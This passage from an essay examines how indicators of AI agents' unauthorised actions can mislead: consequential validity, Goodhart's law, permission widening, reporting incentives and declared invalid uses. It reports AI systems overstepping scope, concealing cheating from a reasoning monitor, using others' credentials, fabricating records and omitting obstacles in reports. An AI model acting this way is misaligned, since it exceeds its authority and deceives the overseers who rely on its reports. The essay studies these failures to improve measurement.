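In the first outcome, the predictions are too low by a factor of about three for every agent. The test is still useful, because researchers can multiply its results by three and check whether the adjusted prediction is accurate for the next agent. In the second, the agent with the best test result has the most violations in use, and multiplying every result by the same number would not correct the ranking. Researchers would have to look for a condition that the test left out, such as a tool that only agent A's customers had connected.

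## Consequences of use

A violation rate that predicts an agent's conduct in deployment well can still become misleading once people base decisions on it. If a developer releases an agent only when its rate is below 5 percent, everyone who works on the agent has a reason to lower the rate, which they can do without improving the agent's conduct. Validity theorists have argued since the late 1980s about whether such effects bear on the validity of a measure or only on whether it should be used.

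### Whether effects bear on validity

Suppose an online marketplace for AI agents removes any agent whose monitor raises alerts on more than 2 percent of its actions. Hospitals soon can no longer buy the agents they relied on.

Messick treats the consequences of using a measure as part of the evidence on its validity. He reasons that people validate a measure for some purpose, that using it for that purpose has effects, some of them unintended, and that a harmful effect can reveal a fault in what the scores mean. For example, the monitor may raise an alert at every use of a password, while hospital work requires dozens of passwords a day. The harm then comes from construct-irrelevant variance, and the marketplace may learn of the fault only because hospitals complain. But Messick doesn't think that harm alone makes a measure invalid. If hospital agents really do overstep more often, hospitals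 still lose them, but that loss is no reason to distrust the monitor.

Shepard (1997), in *The Centrality of Test Use and Consequences for Test Validity*, goes further, arguing that using a test involves claims about what the use will achieve and that validation has to examine those claims too. The marketplace's rule assumes that removing agents will reduce overstepping. If hospitals replace them with worse agents from another seller, that assumption is false. On Shepard's view, this counts against the validity of the use, even if every alert was correct.

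In his reply, *Consequential Validity: Right Concern—Wrong Concept*, Popham (1997) agrees that somebody should study the effects of a test, but defines validity as the accuracy of the inferences people draw from scores. On this view, the inference that hospital agents overstep more is true or false however the marketplace responds. Borsboom and colleagues also reject Messick's first premise, because their definition of validity does not mention purpose.

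*Defining and Distinguishing Validity* (Cizek, 2012) argues that evidence about what a score means should be judged separately from evidence about whether its use is justified, because strong evidence of one kind cannot make up for weak evidence of the other. For example, a monitor's accuracy does not make a harmful rule less harmful. Cizek and his colleagues had also found that published validation studies almost never reported evidence on consequences, although professional standards listed it as a source of validity evidence.

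Kane takes a middle position, in which the evidence needed depends on the claim. If the marketplace only publishes alert rates and claims they show which agents overstep more, it needs no evidence about effects. Once it removes agents, its removal rule becomes part of the interpretation/use argument. Kane would judge the rule by its outcomes, including whether it achieves its aim and whether its negative effects fall mainly on certain groups.

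| What happened | Messick | Shepard | Popham, Borsboom and Cizek | Kane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor mistakes routine password use for overstepping, and hospitals lose good agents | The harm is evidence of invalidity | The use is invalid | The interpretation is wrong | Interpretation and use both fail |
| The monitor is right, but hospitals switch to worse agents | The harm alone is no evidence of invalidity | The use is invalid | The interpretation is valid and the policy is bad | The interpretation stands and the use fails |

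In the first case, all of them would repair the monitor. In the second, they would disagree about who must find out what hospitals did next. Shepard would want evidence on this before anyone recommended the monitor as a basis for removing agents. Popham would consider the makers' work done once the alerts were accurate, and would leave the rest to the marketplace.

One risk of Popham's division of labour is that the marketplace never does its part after the makers have done theirs. But if effects count towards validity, people may call a true result invalid because they dislike what follows from it. A developer could dismiss a violation rate of 20 percent by arguing that publishing it would frighten customers. Judging validity and effects separately avoids this problem, and neither judgement is neglected if somebody is clearly responsible for each.

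### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about monetary policy, where stable relations between the money supply and other economic quantities broke down when central banks tried to use them to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

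Campbell, who devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix with Fiske, arrived at a similar law in the same decade. His version also holds that pressure on an indicator damages the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the Nixon administration's campaign against crime in Washington, during which recorded crime fell partly because police officers left some crimes unrecorded and classified others as less serious. A theft counted in the main crime index only if the goods were worth at least $50, so the count depended heavily on officers' valuations. A laboratory that decides for itself which uninstructed actions are "significant" could lower its incident count in a similar way, and would have a motive to do so if its managers' bonuses depended on that count.

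Choosing a system by its indicator score can also make the score misleading, even when everyone is honest. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an agent, all with a true violation rate of 3 percent, and tests each in 500 runs. The average version will have about 15 violations, but the lowest count will probably be about 8, or 1.6 percent. If the developer releases that version because of its score, it will overstep nearly twice as often as its test result implied. A fresh set of runs for the chosen version would correct the error, provided the developer doesn't respond to a disappointing result by picking another version.

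Training puts far more pressure on an indicator than choosing among 20 versions does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, while a monitor read the model's written reasoning. The monitor's flags were informative at first, but they became rare once the researchers penalised the model for flagged reasoning. The model had stopped writing down its intention to cheat, but it still cheated often.

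OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks misalignment flags during training and uses them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. This puts less direct pressure on the model than penalising it for each flag. But if engineers keep modifying runs until the flags decline, they may end up selecting a model that is better at avoiding detection.

### Widening the permissions

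The operator of an AI agent can turn many unauthorised actions into authorised ones by changing the rules, whereas a police officer can undervalue a stolen bicycle but cannot make the theft legal.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a month and 40 of them exceed its permissions, a rate of 4 percent. The operator then widens its permissions to cover 30 of those 40. The next month the agent behaves exactly as before, but only 10 of its 1,000 actions exceed its permissions, so the rate falls to 1 percent.

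The record contains no false entries. The operator was entitled to permit the 30 actions and did, so 1 percent is the correct rate of unauthorised action in the second month. This does not show that the agent has become more obedient, because the rate depends on both what the agent does and what its principals allow.

Scoring every action against both sets of permissions helps separate the two. In this variation, the agent's conduct does change in the second month.

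| | Actions | Outside both sets of permissions | Outside the old set only | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month, old permissions | 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Second month, new permissions | 1,000 | 14 | 38 | 1.4% |

The published rate has fallen by nearly two thirds. Under the old permissions it would have risen from 4.0 to 5.2 percent, but this comparison is unfair to the agent because it was now allowed to take the 38 actions, and an agent with a new permission can be expected to use it. Only the actions outside both sets of permissions were forbidden in both months. Their number rose from 10 to 14, which could easily be chance, so these figures are not good evidence that the agent became more or less obedient.

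Widening permissions is a legitimate correction when the old limit was a mistake. For example, an operator might have copied its settings from another product and so barred a scheduling agent from reading colleagues' calendars. If 30 of 40 recorded violations are calendar lookups that every user would have approved, the operator should permit them. Keeping the limit would also force reviewers to go through 30 pointless alerts to find the 10 that matter.

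Suppose an AI agent deletes 30 customer records without authorisation, and the operator decides to permit such deletions a week before its safety figures are due. The operator is gaming the indicator, because the deletions no longer count as unauthorised but customers are no safer. The monitor also stops raising an alert when the agent deletes a record.

Many cases will be less clear, and it helps to ask whether the operator would have made the change if nobody were going to see the rate. A written reason that refers to the agent's task is some evidence that it would have, as is a decision by the person responsible for the data rather than the person responsible for the score. Operators who review permissions properly also usually remove some that the agent doesn't need. An operator who only adds permissions, and only where violations have occurred, is fitting the rules to the agent. The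 change should also apply only from the day it takes effect, so the first month's rate stays at 4 percent.

Pressure to lower the rate can also stop operators from narrowing permissions when they should. Suppose a security team withdraws access that an agent rarely needs. The agent sometimes tries to use it anyway, and because these attempts now count as unauthorised, the rate rises from 4 to 7 percent, even though the agent can do less damage than before. A manager whose performance review depends on the rate therefore has an incentive to leave the access in place. Campbell's law predicts this kind of harm, in which a target meant to make agents safer discourages a basic safety measure.

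### What protection and punishment do to reports

People consider what will happen to them if they report an incident. People in aviation learned this early. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. A United crew had made much the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

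The US aviation regulator then set up a reporting programme, but pilots hesitated to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So since 1976, NASA, which cannot punish them, has collected the reports and removed the names. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days and no crime or accident was involved. By the late 1990s, NASA was receiving more than 30,000 reports a year.

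Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment and press exposure for reporting their own errors. In 2000, Denmark passed a law that made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and protected those who made them. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year of the new system, compared with about 15 the year before. Neither air traffic nor the danger of flying can have grown enough in a year to explain a 60-fold increase, so nearly all of it must have come from controllers reporting a larger share of events. Because the law introduced the duty to report and the protection together, the figures don't show how much each contributed.

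*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found a similar effect in medicine. In a study of medication errors in eight hospital units, better-led teams had higher rates of detected errors, the opposite of what Edmondson expected. A second researcher, who didn't know the rates, observed and interviewed the staff, and found that nurses talked openly about mistakes in the units with high rates and feared blame in those with low rates. Eight units is a small sample, but the interviews provide an explanation for the difference in rates.

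Such effects can be large because reports capture so few cases. Classen and colleagues (2011) used several methods to look for patient harm in three US hospitals and found 393 cases, of which the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four. When staff report only about 1 percent of cases, a rise to 2 percent doubles the count.

More reports can be a sign of better safety practice, because staff who report openly give a hospital the chance to fix problems. They are weaker evidence of better results for patients. Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) found that English hospitals with higher reporting rates had better results in staff surveys about safety culture, but found no apparent link between reporting rates and mortality.

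Organisations can also use increased reporting to explain away a real rise in incidents. Recorded errors by US air traffic controllers rose by 53 percent between 2009 and 2010, and the regulator attributed the rise to a new programme that protected those who reported. The Department of Transportation's inspector general checked this explanation in a 2013 audit. Errors had risen by 39 percent at control centres where computers had detected them automatically for years. Automatic detection doesn't depend on willingness to report, so part of the increase was probably real.

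AI developers face the same incentives. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too. Other developers can learn from that case, as TWA's pilots could have learned from United's. If developers were ranked by the number of cases they disclosed, OpenAI would rank worse for having published it.

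A confidential register run by a body without the power to punish would remove some of that pressure, but it would not be enough by itself. Unlike a pilot, who usually knows about his own mistake, a company has to search its logs to find out what its agents did. Protecting those who report does little when a company has chosen not to search. The register would also need a check like the American one, such as the rate of blocked actions at companies that log every block automatically.

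### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests of scope and honesty affected a major product launch in 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also mentioned how the model communicates its work to users. In some tests, it had not accurately disclosed what it had done.

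Little else about the measures is public. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not say which ones. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used external tools when that could be unsafe. It had also improved at avoiding "model laziness", which means stopping before the task is finished.

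The tests run on the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, suggest what the two evaluations might have been. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on respecting warnings, declining to exploit a honeypot (a target planted as a temptation) and deception in coding tasks. Knowing which tests were used would still not show how much worse GPT-6.1 did. If GPT-6 Astra had committed no violations in one of them, for example, a single violation would have made GPT-6.1 "worse", and rates of 1 percent and 40 percent would both fit Jain's description.

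Results reported under the same test name may come from different versions of the test. On 22 September, six days before the announcement, OpenAI noted in the system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. OpenAI could therefore have compared the two models on the same version, but it has not said whether it did.

The improvement in "laziness" makes the comparison harder to interpret, because an agent that gives up early reaches fewer of the limits it could exceed. Suppose the old model gets far enough to meet a limit in 60 percent of tasks and the new one in 90 percent, and both exceed the limit 5 percent of the time when they meet it. Their violation rates are 3.0 and 4.5 percent. The new model is no more likely to exceed a limit it meets, but it would do more damage on the same tasks. Digital Trends reports that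 Jain finds it difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope with letting it push through obstacles. A developer that rewarded only a low violation rate could get one by making its agents give up sooner.

None of this makes the decision wrong. A cautious decision can be right on weak evidence if a mistaken release would cost much more than a delay. In the simplest case, a developer should hold a model back when:

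chance that the model is really worse > cost of delay ÷ cost of releasing a worse model

If releasing a worse model would do 20 times as much harm as delaying the release, a 5 percent chance that the model is worse is enough to justify the delay. Readers can therefore infer little from the decision about how strong the test results were. OpenAI also says that it bases deployment decisions on much besides scores from fixed tests, including observations from internal use and adversarial testing.

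Some evidence supports using tests of this kind to compare one model version with the next, though with less confidence in the exact rates. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the tests overstated the problem for those models. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

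The next release makes OpenAI's standard for releasing a model harder to identify. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card as reporting that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

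OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 for two faults, one of which was its reporting to users. Evidently, OpenAI did not require a new model to match GPT-6 Astra on every aspect of honest reporting. GPT-6.1 may have regressed much further, or its problems with scope may have mattered more, but the published information doesn't settle this. The card also reports more signs of evaluation awareness in the new model, so similar test scores may not mean similar conduct in use.

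Tests of scope and deception are more exposed to Goodhart's law after a launch has depended on them. OpenAI tracks the same fixed tests across generations of models, which makes comparisons easier but also makes the tests easier for its developers to optimise for. The company's auditor agents are harder to optimise for because they change tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour. They have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. When an audit reveals a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI adds a new fixed test, which developers can then optimise for too.

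### Headline counts and public opinion

No published study appears to have measured whether headline counts of AI incidents change policy or public belief. Such effects are plausible, since "AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month" is easy to remember and the July figure behind it received wide coverage, although coverage does not show that anyone changed their mind.

The timing of events in 2026 is weak evidence that incident counts influence policy. In September, within weeks of those headlines, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. But the attack on Hugging Face had also become public that summer, and Bloomberg links the calls to a series of security incidents without mentioning a count. A single well-documented case may influence policy more than a total does.

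Public belief may not follow published statistics. In most of Gallup's surveys since the 1990s, a majority of Americans have said that crime was rising nationally, including in many years when it fell. If people form their views of AI in a similar way, from memorable stories, a count of unauthorised actions by AI systems might influence those views less than its makers hope or its critics fear, whether or not it is accurate.

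A survey experiment could directly test whether the headline about the doubling changes beliefs. Researchers would randomly assign people to three groups. The first would see the headline, the second would see the same figure along with the higher daily rate from late winter, and the third would see an unrelated story. Each group would then estimate how likely an AI agent is to disobey its user. If the first group's estimates were higher than the third's, the headline would have changed beliefs. If the second group's estimates were close to the third's, adding one sentence about the late-winter rate to the news story would have prevented most of that change.

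## Declared invalid uses

In 1982 the College Board, which runs the SAT, a US university admissions test, published each state's average score and warned people not to rank states by it. Education Week's *Some Caveats on Comparing SAT Scores* (1986) reports that the board had refused to release state averages, but that in 1981 a publication compiled its own table and got some of the scores wrong. The board then issued the averages itself to make sure they were right, with a statement that comparing states or schools "on the basis of S.A.T. scores alone is invalid".

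The board had a good reason, since students choose whether to take the SAT. Suppose two states would each average 900 points, with a standard deviation of 200, if every student took the test. In one state only the strongest 10% take it, and in the other the strongest 60% do. If scores follow a bell curve, the published averages will be about 1,250 and 1,030, even though the two states' students are equally good overall.

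A declared invalid use is an interpretation or decision that an indicator's makers say its evidence does not support. The College Board has warned against ranking states by their average SAT scores, but such rankings would be just as unsound without the warning. The declaration affects who has to supply evidence and may affect what readers conclude.

### Rules for test makers and test users

Educational testing has written rules for such warnings. The main US guidance is AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional bodies publish jointly. Under Standard 1.1 of the 2014 edition, test developers should set out how they intend people to interpret and use the scores. Standard 1.3 covers any "common or likely interpretation" that nobody has evaluated or that the evidence contradicts. Developers should make this clear, and potential users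 "should be strongly cautioned about making unsupported interpretations". (An earlier wording, reprinted in a paper on back pain, *A validity-driven approach to the understanding of the personal and societal burden*, lacks "strongly".)

Test developers do not have to foresee every absurd use, but a comment on Standard 1.3 calls for a specific warning when experience suggests that people will misuse a test in a certain way. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has such experience, because Common Dreams presented its incident count as a rate. Publishers of incident counts are not obliged to follow rules written for tests, but the reasoning applies equally well to them.

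Under Standard 1.4, a user who interprets a score in a way that nobody has validated must justify the new interpretation, with new evidence if necessary. The *Standards* give the example of a school district that turns away children who score low on a kindergarten readiness test. The developer must show that the test measures readiness, while the district must justify turning children away, because those with low scores might benefit most from attending. The College Board likewise encourages users of its scores to carry out their own validation studies.

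These rules leave room for new uses. Cronbach chaired the committee that wrote the first version, published in 1954. In remarks published by the National Academies, he recalls that the committee rejected a seal of approval for good tests because no seal could separate a test's sound uses from its unacceptable or unresearched ones. Certifying a test for one use would also have hinted that practitioners should not try similar uses, and Cronbach wanted them to try any reasonable application and check the result. A good declaration therefore distinguishes uses that the evidence contradicts, which researchers should avoid, from untested uses, which they may well want to investigate.

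*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar practice for machine learning. A model card is a short document that developers release with a trained model, and it includes a list of out-of-scope uses. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, rules out using the program to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged how faces looked, not what anyone felt. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol and colleagues, 2024) adapts the format to benchmarks and also has a field for out-of-scope uses.

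A figure published every month needs its warning where people read it. MIT puts notes on interpretation on the same page as its incident tracker's charts, including a note that an AI classifier produced the data. One of the ready-made charts shows the severity of harm, on which two reviewers in MIT's pilot study agreed only weakly. Someone who sees only a screenshot of that chart may miss the notes.

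### What a declaration changes

A company might publish the number of alerts its monitor raises per 1,000 sessions and declare that this figure cannot show which of two AI models is more likely to act without authorisation.

A company that declares alert rates invalid for ranking models by safety removes the claim that they can do so from its interpretation/use argument. It no longer needs evidence for that claim, and showing that alert rates rank models badly does not refute anything the company claims. This holds only while the company keeps to its declaration. If it later uses alert rates to announce in a press release which model is safest, it brings the claim back into its argument without having evidence for it.

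Anyone else who ranks the models must now justify the ranking with their own evidence, because they cannot cite the company's authority for it, even if it is true. For example, a customer who gave both models the same tasks and permissions and then reviewed the alerts has grounds for a comparison that the company never had.

A declaration that a use is invalid has no effect on readers who never see it. Suppose an alert rate passes from a technical paper to a press release, then to a newspaper, then to a website that summarises the newspaper. If each writer repeats the rate but keeps the warning against invalid uses only 60 percent of the time, the warning will reach the website's readers in about 22 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The National Research Council examined a similar problem after Congress asked how to prevent the misuse of school tests. It concluded that defining appropriate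 uses is necessary but does not ensure that anyone will respect them, and that professional standards and lawsuits are inadequate by themselves.

Declaring some uses invalid does not show that the remaining uses are valid. An insurer might base premiums on the alert rate because the company did not rule this out, but the company may never have thought of insurers. Even the uses that the company recommends need their own evidence. A long list of exclusions can make this easy to forget, because readers may take the company's frankness about some uses as assurance about the rest.

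### Four cautions compared

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who produced the Centre's count of 698 incidents, state that their method cannot compare models' propensity to scheme or reliably track changes in that propensity over time. They also rule out using the model's scores from 0 to 9 as an absolute measure of severity or likelihood. The scores are meant to help people decide what to investigate first. If the observatory's later statements about a growing share of "higher severity" incidents rest on these scores, they come close to the excluded use.

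The caution about propensity is near the end of the paper, in the discussion of limitations. The abstract reports the 4.9-fold increase without this caution and describes it as an increase in "monthly real-world incidents", while the heading for the same result in the findings refers to "reported" incidents. By omitting "reported", the abstract presents growth in reports as growth in what AI systems do.

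Uuk and colleagues caution in their abstract and executive summary that "weakly plausible" describes the evidence and does not mean that the risk is small. A probability also depends on what one believed before seeing the evidence. Suppose a result is twice as likely to appear if a model has some dangerous property as if it does not. The same weak evidence should move someone who initially put the chance of the property at 10 percent up to 18 percent, and someone who put it at 60 percent up to 75 percent.

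Uuk and colleagues caution that "weakly plausible" does not mean the risk is unlikely, but their label makes this harder to remember. In ordinary English, something weakly plausible is rather unlikely, so anyone who quotes the phrase without its definition will mislead readers. "Limited supporting evidence" would have needed less explanation. They also warn that the rating, which covers systems up to mid-2025, provides little information about more capable ones and does not refute the theoretical arguments for the risk.

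Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence behind them. But if weak evidence does not indicate that a risk is small, it is not obviously a reason to devote fewer resources to it. The advice could be right if regulators know better how to reduce the well-documented risks, though the ratings do not cover remedies. Uuk and colleagues partly address this problem by asking regulators not to demand the same standard of evidence for every type of risk.

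METR's caution applies to every use of its figures that depends on an exact value. In June 2026 it published three readings of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and called none of them robust. A time horizon is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anyone who wants to add Sol to a trend line needs one dependable reading and does not have it. Nor can they treat the lowest and highest readings as a margin of error, because all three could be wrong in the same direction. (Even a robust time horizon would measure capability, and so would not show how often the model exceeds its authority.)

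Publishing three readings instead of one with a footnote makes it harder for a journalist to leave out the uncertainty by accident, because they have to choose a reading or explain why there are three. They can still easily leave it out deliberately by quoting only the most striking reading.

AISI relied mainly on describing its test conditions, such as open internet access and disabled cyber classifiers, as Standard 1.10 of the *Standards* recommends. Under that standard, developers should describe how they collected their data in enough detail for users to judge its relevance to their own situation, and should point out any conditions that differ from normal use. The reader then has to infer what those conditions rule out. A specialist can do this, but someone who doesn't know what a cyber classifier does probably won't see why disabling it matters.

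### What reached readers

AISI's conditions reached at least some general readers. An opinion piece in Eurasia Review gives the result of 10 runs out of 122, says it "must not be read as a failure rate" for commercial AI, and explains why in the same paragraph. The conditions may have been repeated along with the result because it is hard to describe what the agents did on the open internet without mentioning that they had access to it.

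News stories can easily leave out the Centre's statistical caution about propensity. Slashdot's *Number of AI Chatbots Ignoring Human Instructions Increasing, Study Says* quotes the Guardian as reporting that the study charted "a five-fold rise in misbehavior". Slashdot's headline also changes the unit from incidents to chatbots, but incidents could rise fivefold without any increase in the number of chatbots that ignore instructions.

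Reports on the July figure cautioned about the size of the count but not about its trend. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, notes that the data are only partial because they come from users' posts on X. Eastern Eye repeats the observatory's view that its figures probably underestimate the problem, and reports that researchers see deceptive and misaligned actions becoming more common. A warning that the true number is higher makes the story more alarming, so a journalist has little reason to cut it. But the trend depends on whether the share of missed cases changes.

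News coverage changed other details too. Sina's headline put the July increase at 93.76 percent, but a rise from 158 incidents to 306 is 93.67 percent, so two digits were swapped. PhoneArena's *Rogue AI is out of control, regulators call for emergency measures* credits "UK regulators" with the call for action, but a think tank runs the observatory, and AISI, which funds it, is not a regulator. Readers who believe a regulator backs a number have less reason to look for its limitations.

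Official bodies are no more reliable in this respect. The OECD entry that recorded the July news as an incident has a disclaimer against reporting its contents as the OECD's official views, but the disclaimer doesn't cover what a near-doubling of the count can support. The College Board issued a plainly worded warning with its scores, yet during the 1980s the US Department of Education still displayed the state averages on a wall chart that ranked the states. Cronbach, in his remarks for the National Academies, calls the chart "totally misleading" and says that no amount of professional criticism could get rid of it.

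Indicator developers can't do much about a government department that ignores their warnings, but they can make accidental misuse less likely by putting the caveat in the figure's name. Once someone copies "319 incidents" out of the paper, it reads as a statement about AI behaviour. "319 incidents reported on X" would still be accurate in a headline, and a writer would have to delete words to make it misleading.

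### Disclaiming one trend and keeping another

In the Centre's declaration, Shaffer Shane and colleagues disclaim conclusions about trends in propensity, but they say that their data can indicate whether prevalence is rising or falling. This raises the question of whether they can give up the first claim and keep the second.

The best argument that they can starts from the parts of the count. Leaving false alarms aside:

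growth in count = growth in use × growth in propensity × growth in share recorded

The number of oversteps depends only on how much the systems are used and on their propensity to overstep. Inferring a trend in prevalence therefore requires knowing how the share of oversteps that is recorded has changed. Inferring a trend in propensity also requires knowing how use has changed. The claim about prevalence needs less evidence, so a researcher can consistently accept it and reject the claim about propensity.

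A rough limit on changes in reporting may be enough to show that oversteps increased. If the share recorded had at most tripled during the study, the 4.9-fold growth in the count would mean that the number of oversteps grew at least 1.6-fold (4.9 ÷ 3). Propensity could still have risen or fallen. With 1.6-fold growth in oversteps, it would have risen by about 60 percent if use had stayed the same and fallen by about 20 percent if use had doubled.

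The best counterargument is that one reason for the disclaimer, a possible change in reporting, undermines the claim about prevalence as much as the claim about propensity. Wider use, another possible cause that Shaffer Shane and colleagues list, undermines only the claim about propensity. They give no limit like the one above, so a reader who accepts that reporting may have changed enough to spoil one trend has no reason to trust the other. Smaller increases are especially vulnerable. The July count was 1.94 times the June count, so if the share of oversteps recorded doubled after a month of news about rogue agents, the actual number fell slightly.

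Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients and doctors report suspected side effects of medicines. The comparison supports their method less than it may seem to. The scheme is good at drawing attention to unexpected reactions, but the agency that runs it warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a reaction is, partly because publicity affects how many people report.

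One claim can therefore be rejected without rejecting the other, but the objection about reporting applies to both. The Centre can keep its claim about prevalence if it can set an upper limit on how much reporting has changed, for example by surveying a fixed group of users about which mishaps they notice and post. Until then, its data support treating a sudden rise as a reason to investigate, a more modest use that the Centre also recommends. This use doesn't require knowing in advance whether agents, their users or posting habits changed, because the investigation is meant to find that out.

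### One monitor, two uses

The same indicator value can be good enough for one purpose and misleading for another. Suppose 20 companies run coding agents under a shared monitor. In three months, the monitor reads 2,000,000 sessions and flags 4,000 of them. Reviewers check a random sample of the flags and find that half are false.

This monitor is very useful for choosing which sessions to review. Reviewers who read 400 flagged sessions will find about 200 oversteps. If they read 400 sessions chosen at random, they will probably find one or none, even if the monitor misses as many oversteps as it catches. A false flag takes them a few minutes to review.

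The same flags can rank companies in the wrong order. The table shows two of the 20, each with 100,000 sessions.

| | Flags | Genuine | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 220 | 60 | 160 |
| Company B | 180 | 140 | 40 |

Half of these 400 flags are false, the same share as in the whole sample. Company A has more flags, but company B's agents overstepped more than twice as often, at least among the cases the monitor detected. Perhaps A's agents often delete temporary files, and the monitor wrongly flags this as destruction.

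The false flags cause this problem because they are unevenly distributed between the companies, not because there are so many. If half of the flags at each company were false, A would have 120 flags and B 280, and the ranking would be correct. To compare the companies, someone could therefore review 100 random flags at each. They would confirm about 27 at A and 78 at B, which gives estimates of 60 and 140 genuine cases, with margins of error of about 14 and 10. They would still need to check that the monitor misses a similar share of oversteps at both companies.

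### A complete declaration

Buros, a centre that reviews commercial tests, suggests questions to ask about a test, such as what its publisher intends it for, which interpretations are restricted and who should take it. A declaration for an AI indicator can cover similar points. It should also specify what evidence would justify lifting each exclusion and when the declaration expires. Here is an example declaration for the invented monitor.

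| | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Figure | 20 unreviewed flags per 10,000 agent sessions, July to September 2026 |
| Construct | Unauthorised autonomous action, including errors and blocked attempts, but not actions that an attacker directed |
| Population | All sessions of coding agents at the 20 participating companies |
| Unit | One flagged session, before human review, however many actions the monitor flagged in it |
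| Supported use: choosing sessions to review | Reviewers confirmed 200 of a random sample of 400 flags |
| Supported use: planning reviewers' time | At six minutes each, 4,000 flags take 400 hours |
| Sentence to print with the figure | "About half of these flags are false, and the rate does not show whose agents behave worse." |

The exclusions follow, with a note of whether the evidence contradicts the use or nobody has tested it.

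| Invalid use | Reason | Evidence that would lift the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stating how often agents overstep | Contradicted: half of the flags are false, and the monitor misses an unknown number of cases | Full review of random flagged and unflagged sessions, and planted violations to measure the share missed |
| Ranking companies | Contradicted: 73 percent of flags were false at one company and 22 percent at another | At least 100 reviewed flags per company, and similar detection rates for planted violations |
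| Claiming that agents have become more or less inclined to overstep | Untested: tasks and permissions change from quarter to quarter | A count of sessions that offered an opportunity to overstep, and similar accuracy in each quarter |
| Describing agents that do other kinds of work | Untested: the monitor has read only the logs of coding agents | A reviewed sample of flagged and unflagged sessions from that kind of work |
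| Releasing an agent because its rate is low | Untested: an agent might keep some of its actions out of the logs | A comparison with independent network records, and proof that agents with low rates cause fewer incidents after release |

The supported uses expire on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the makers change the monitor's model or instructions, if companies with more than a tenth of the sessions join or leave, or if reviewers confirm fewer than 40 percent of the flags in a quarterly sample. They also expire early if a participating company ties anyone's pay to the rate, because its staff would then have a reason to keep sessions away from the monitor. Each exclusion remains in force, even after the supported uses expire, until somebody produces the evidence listed beside it.
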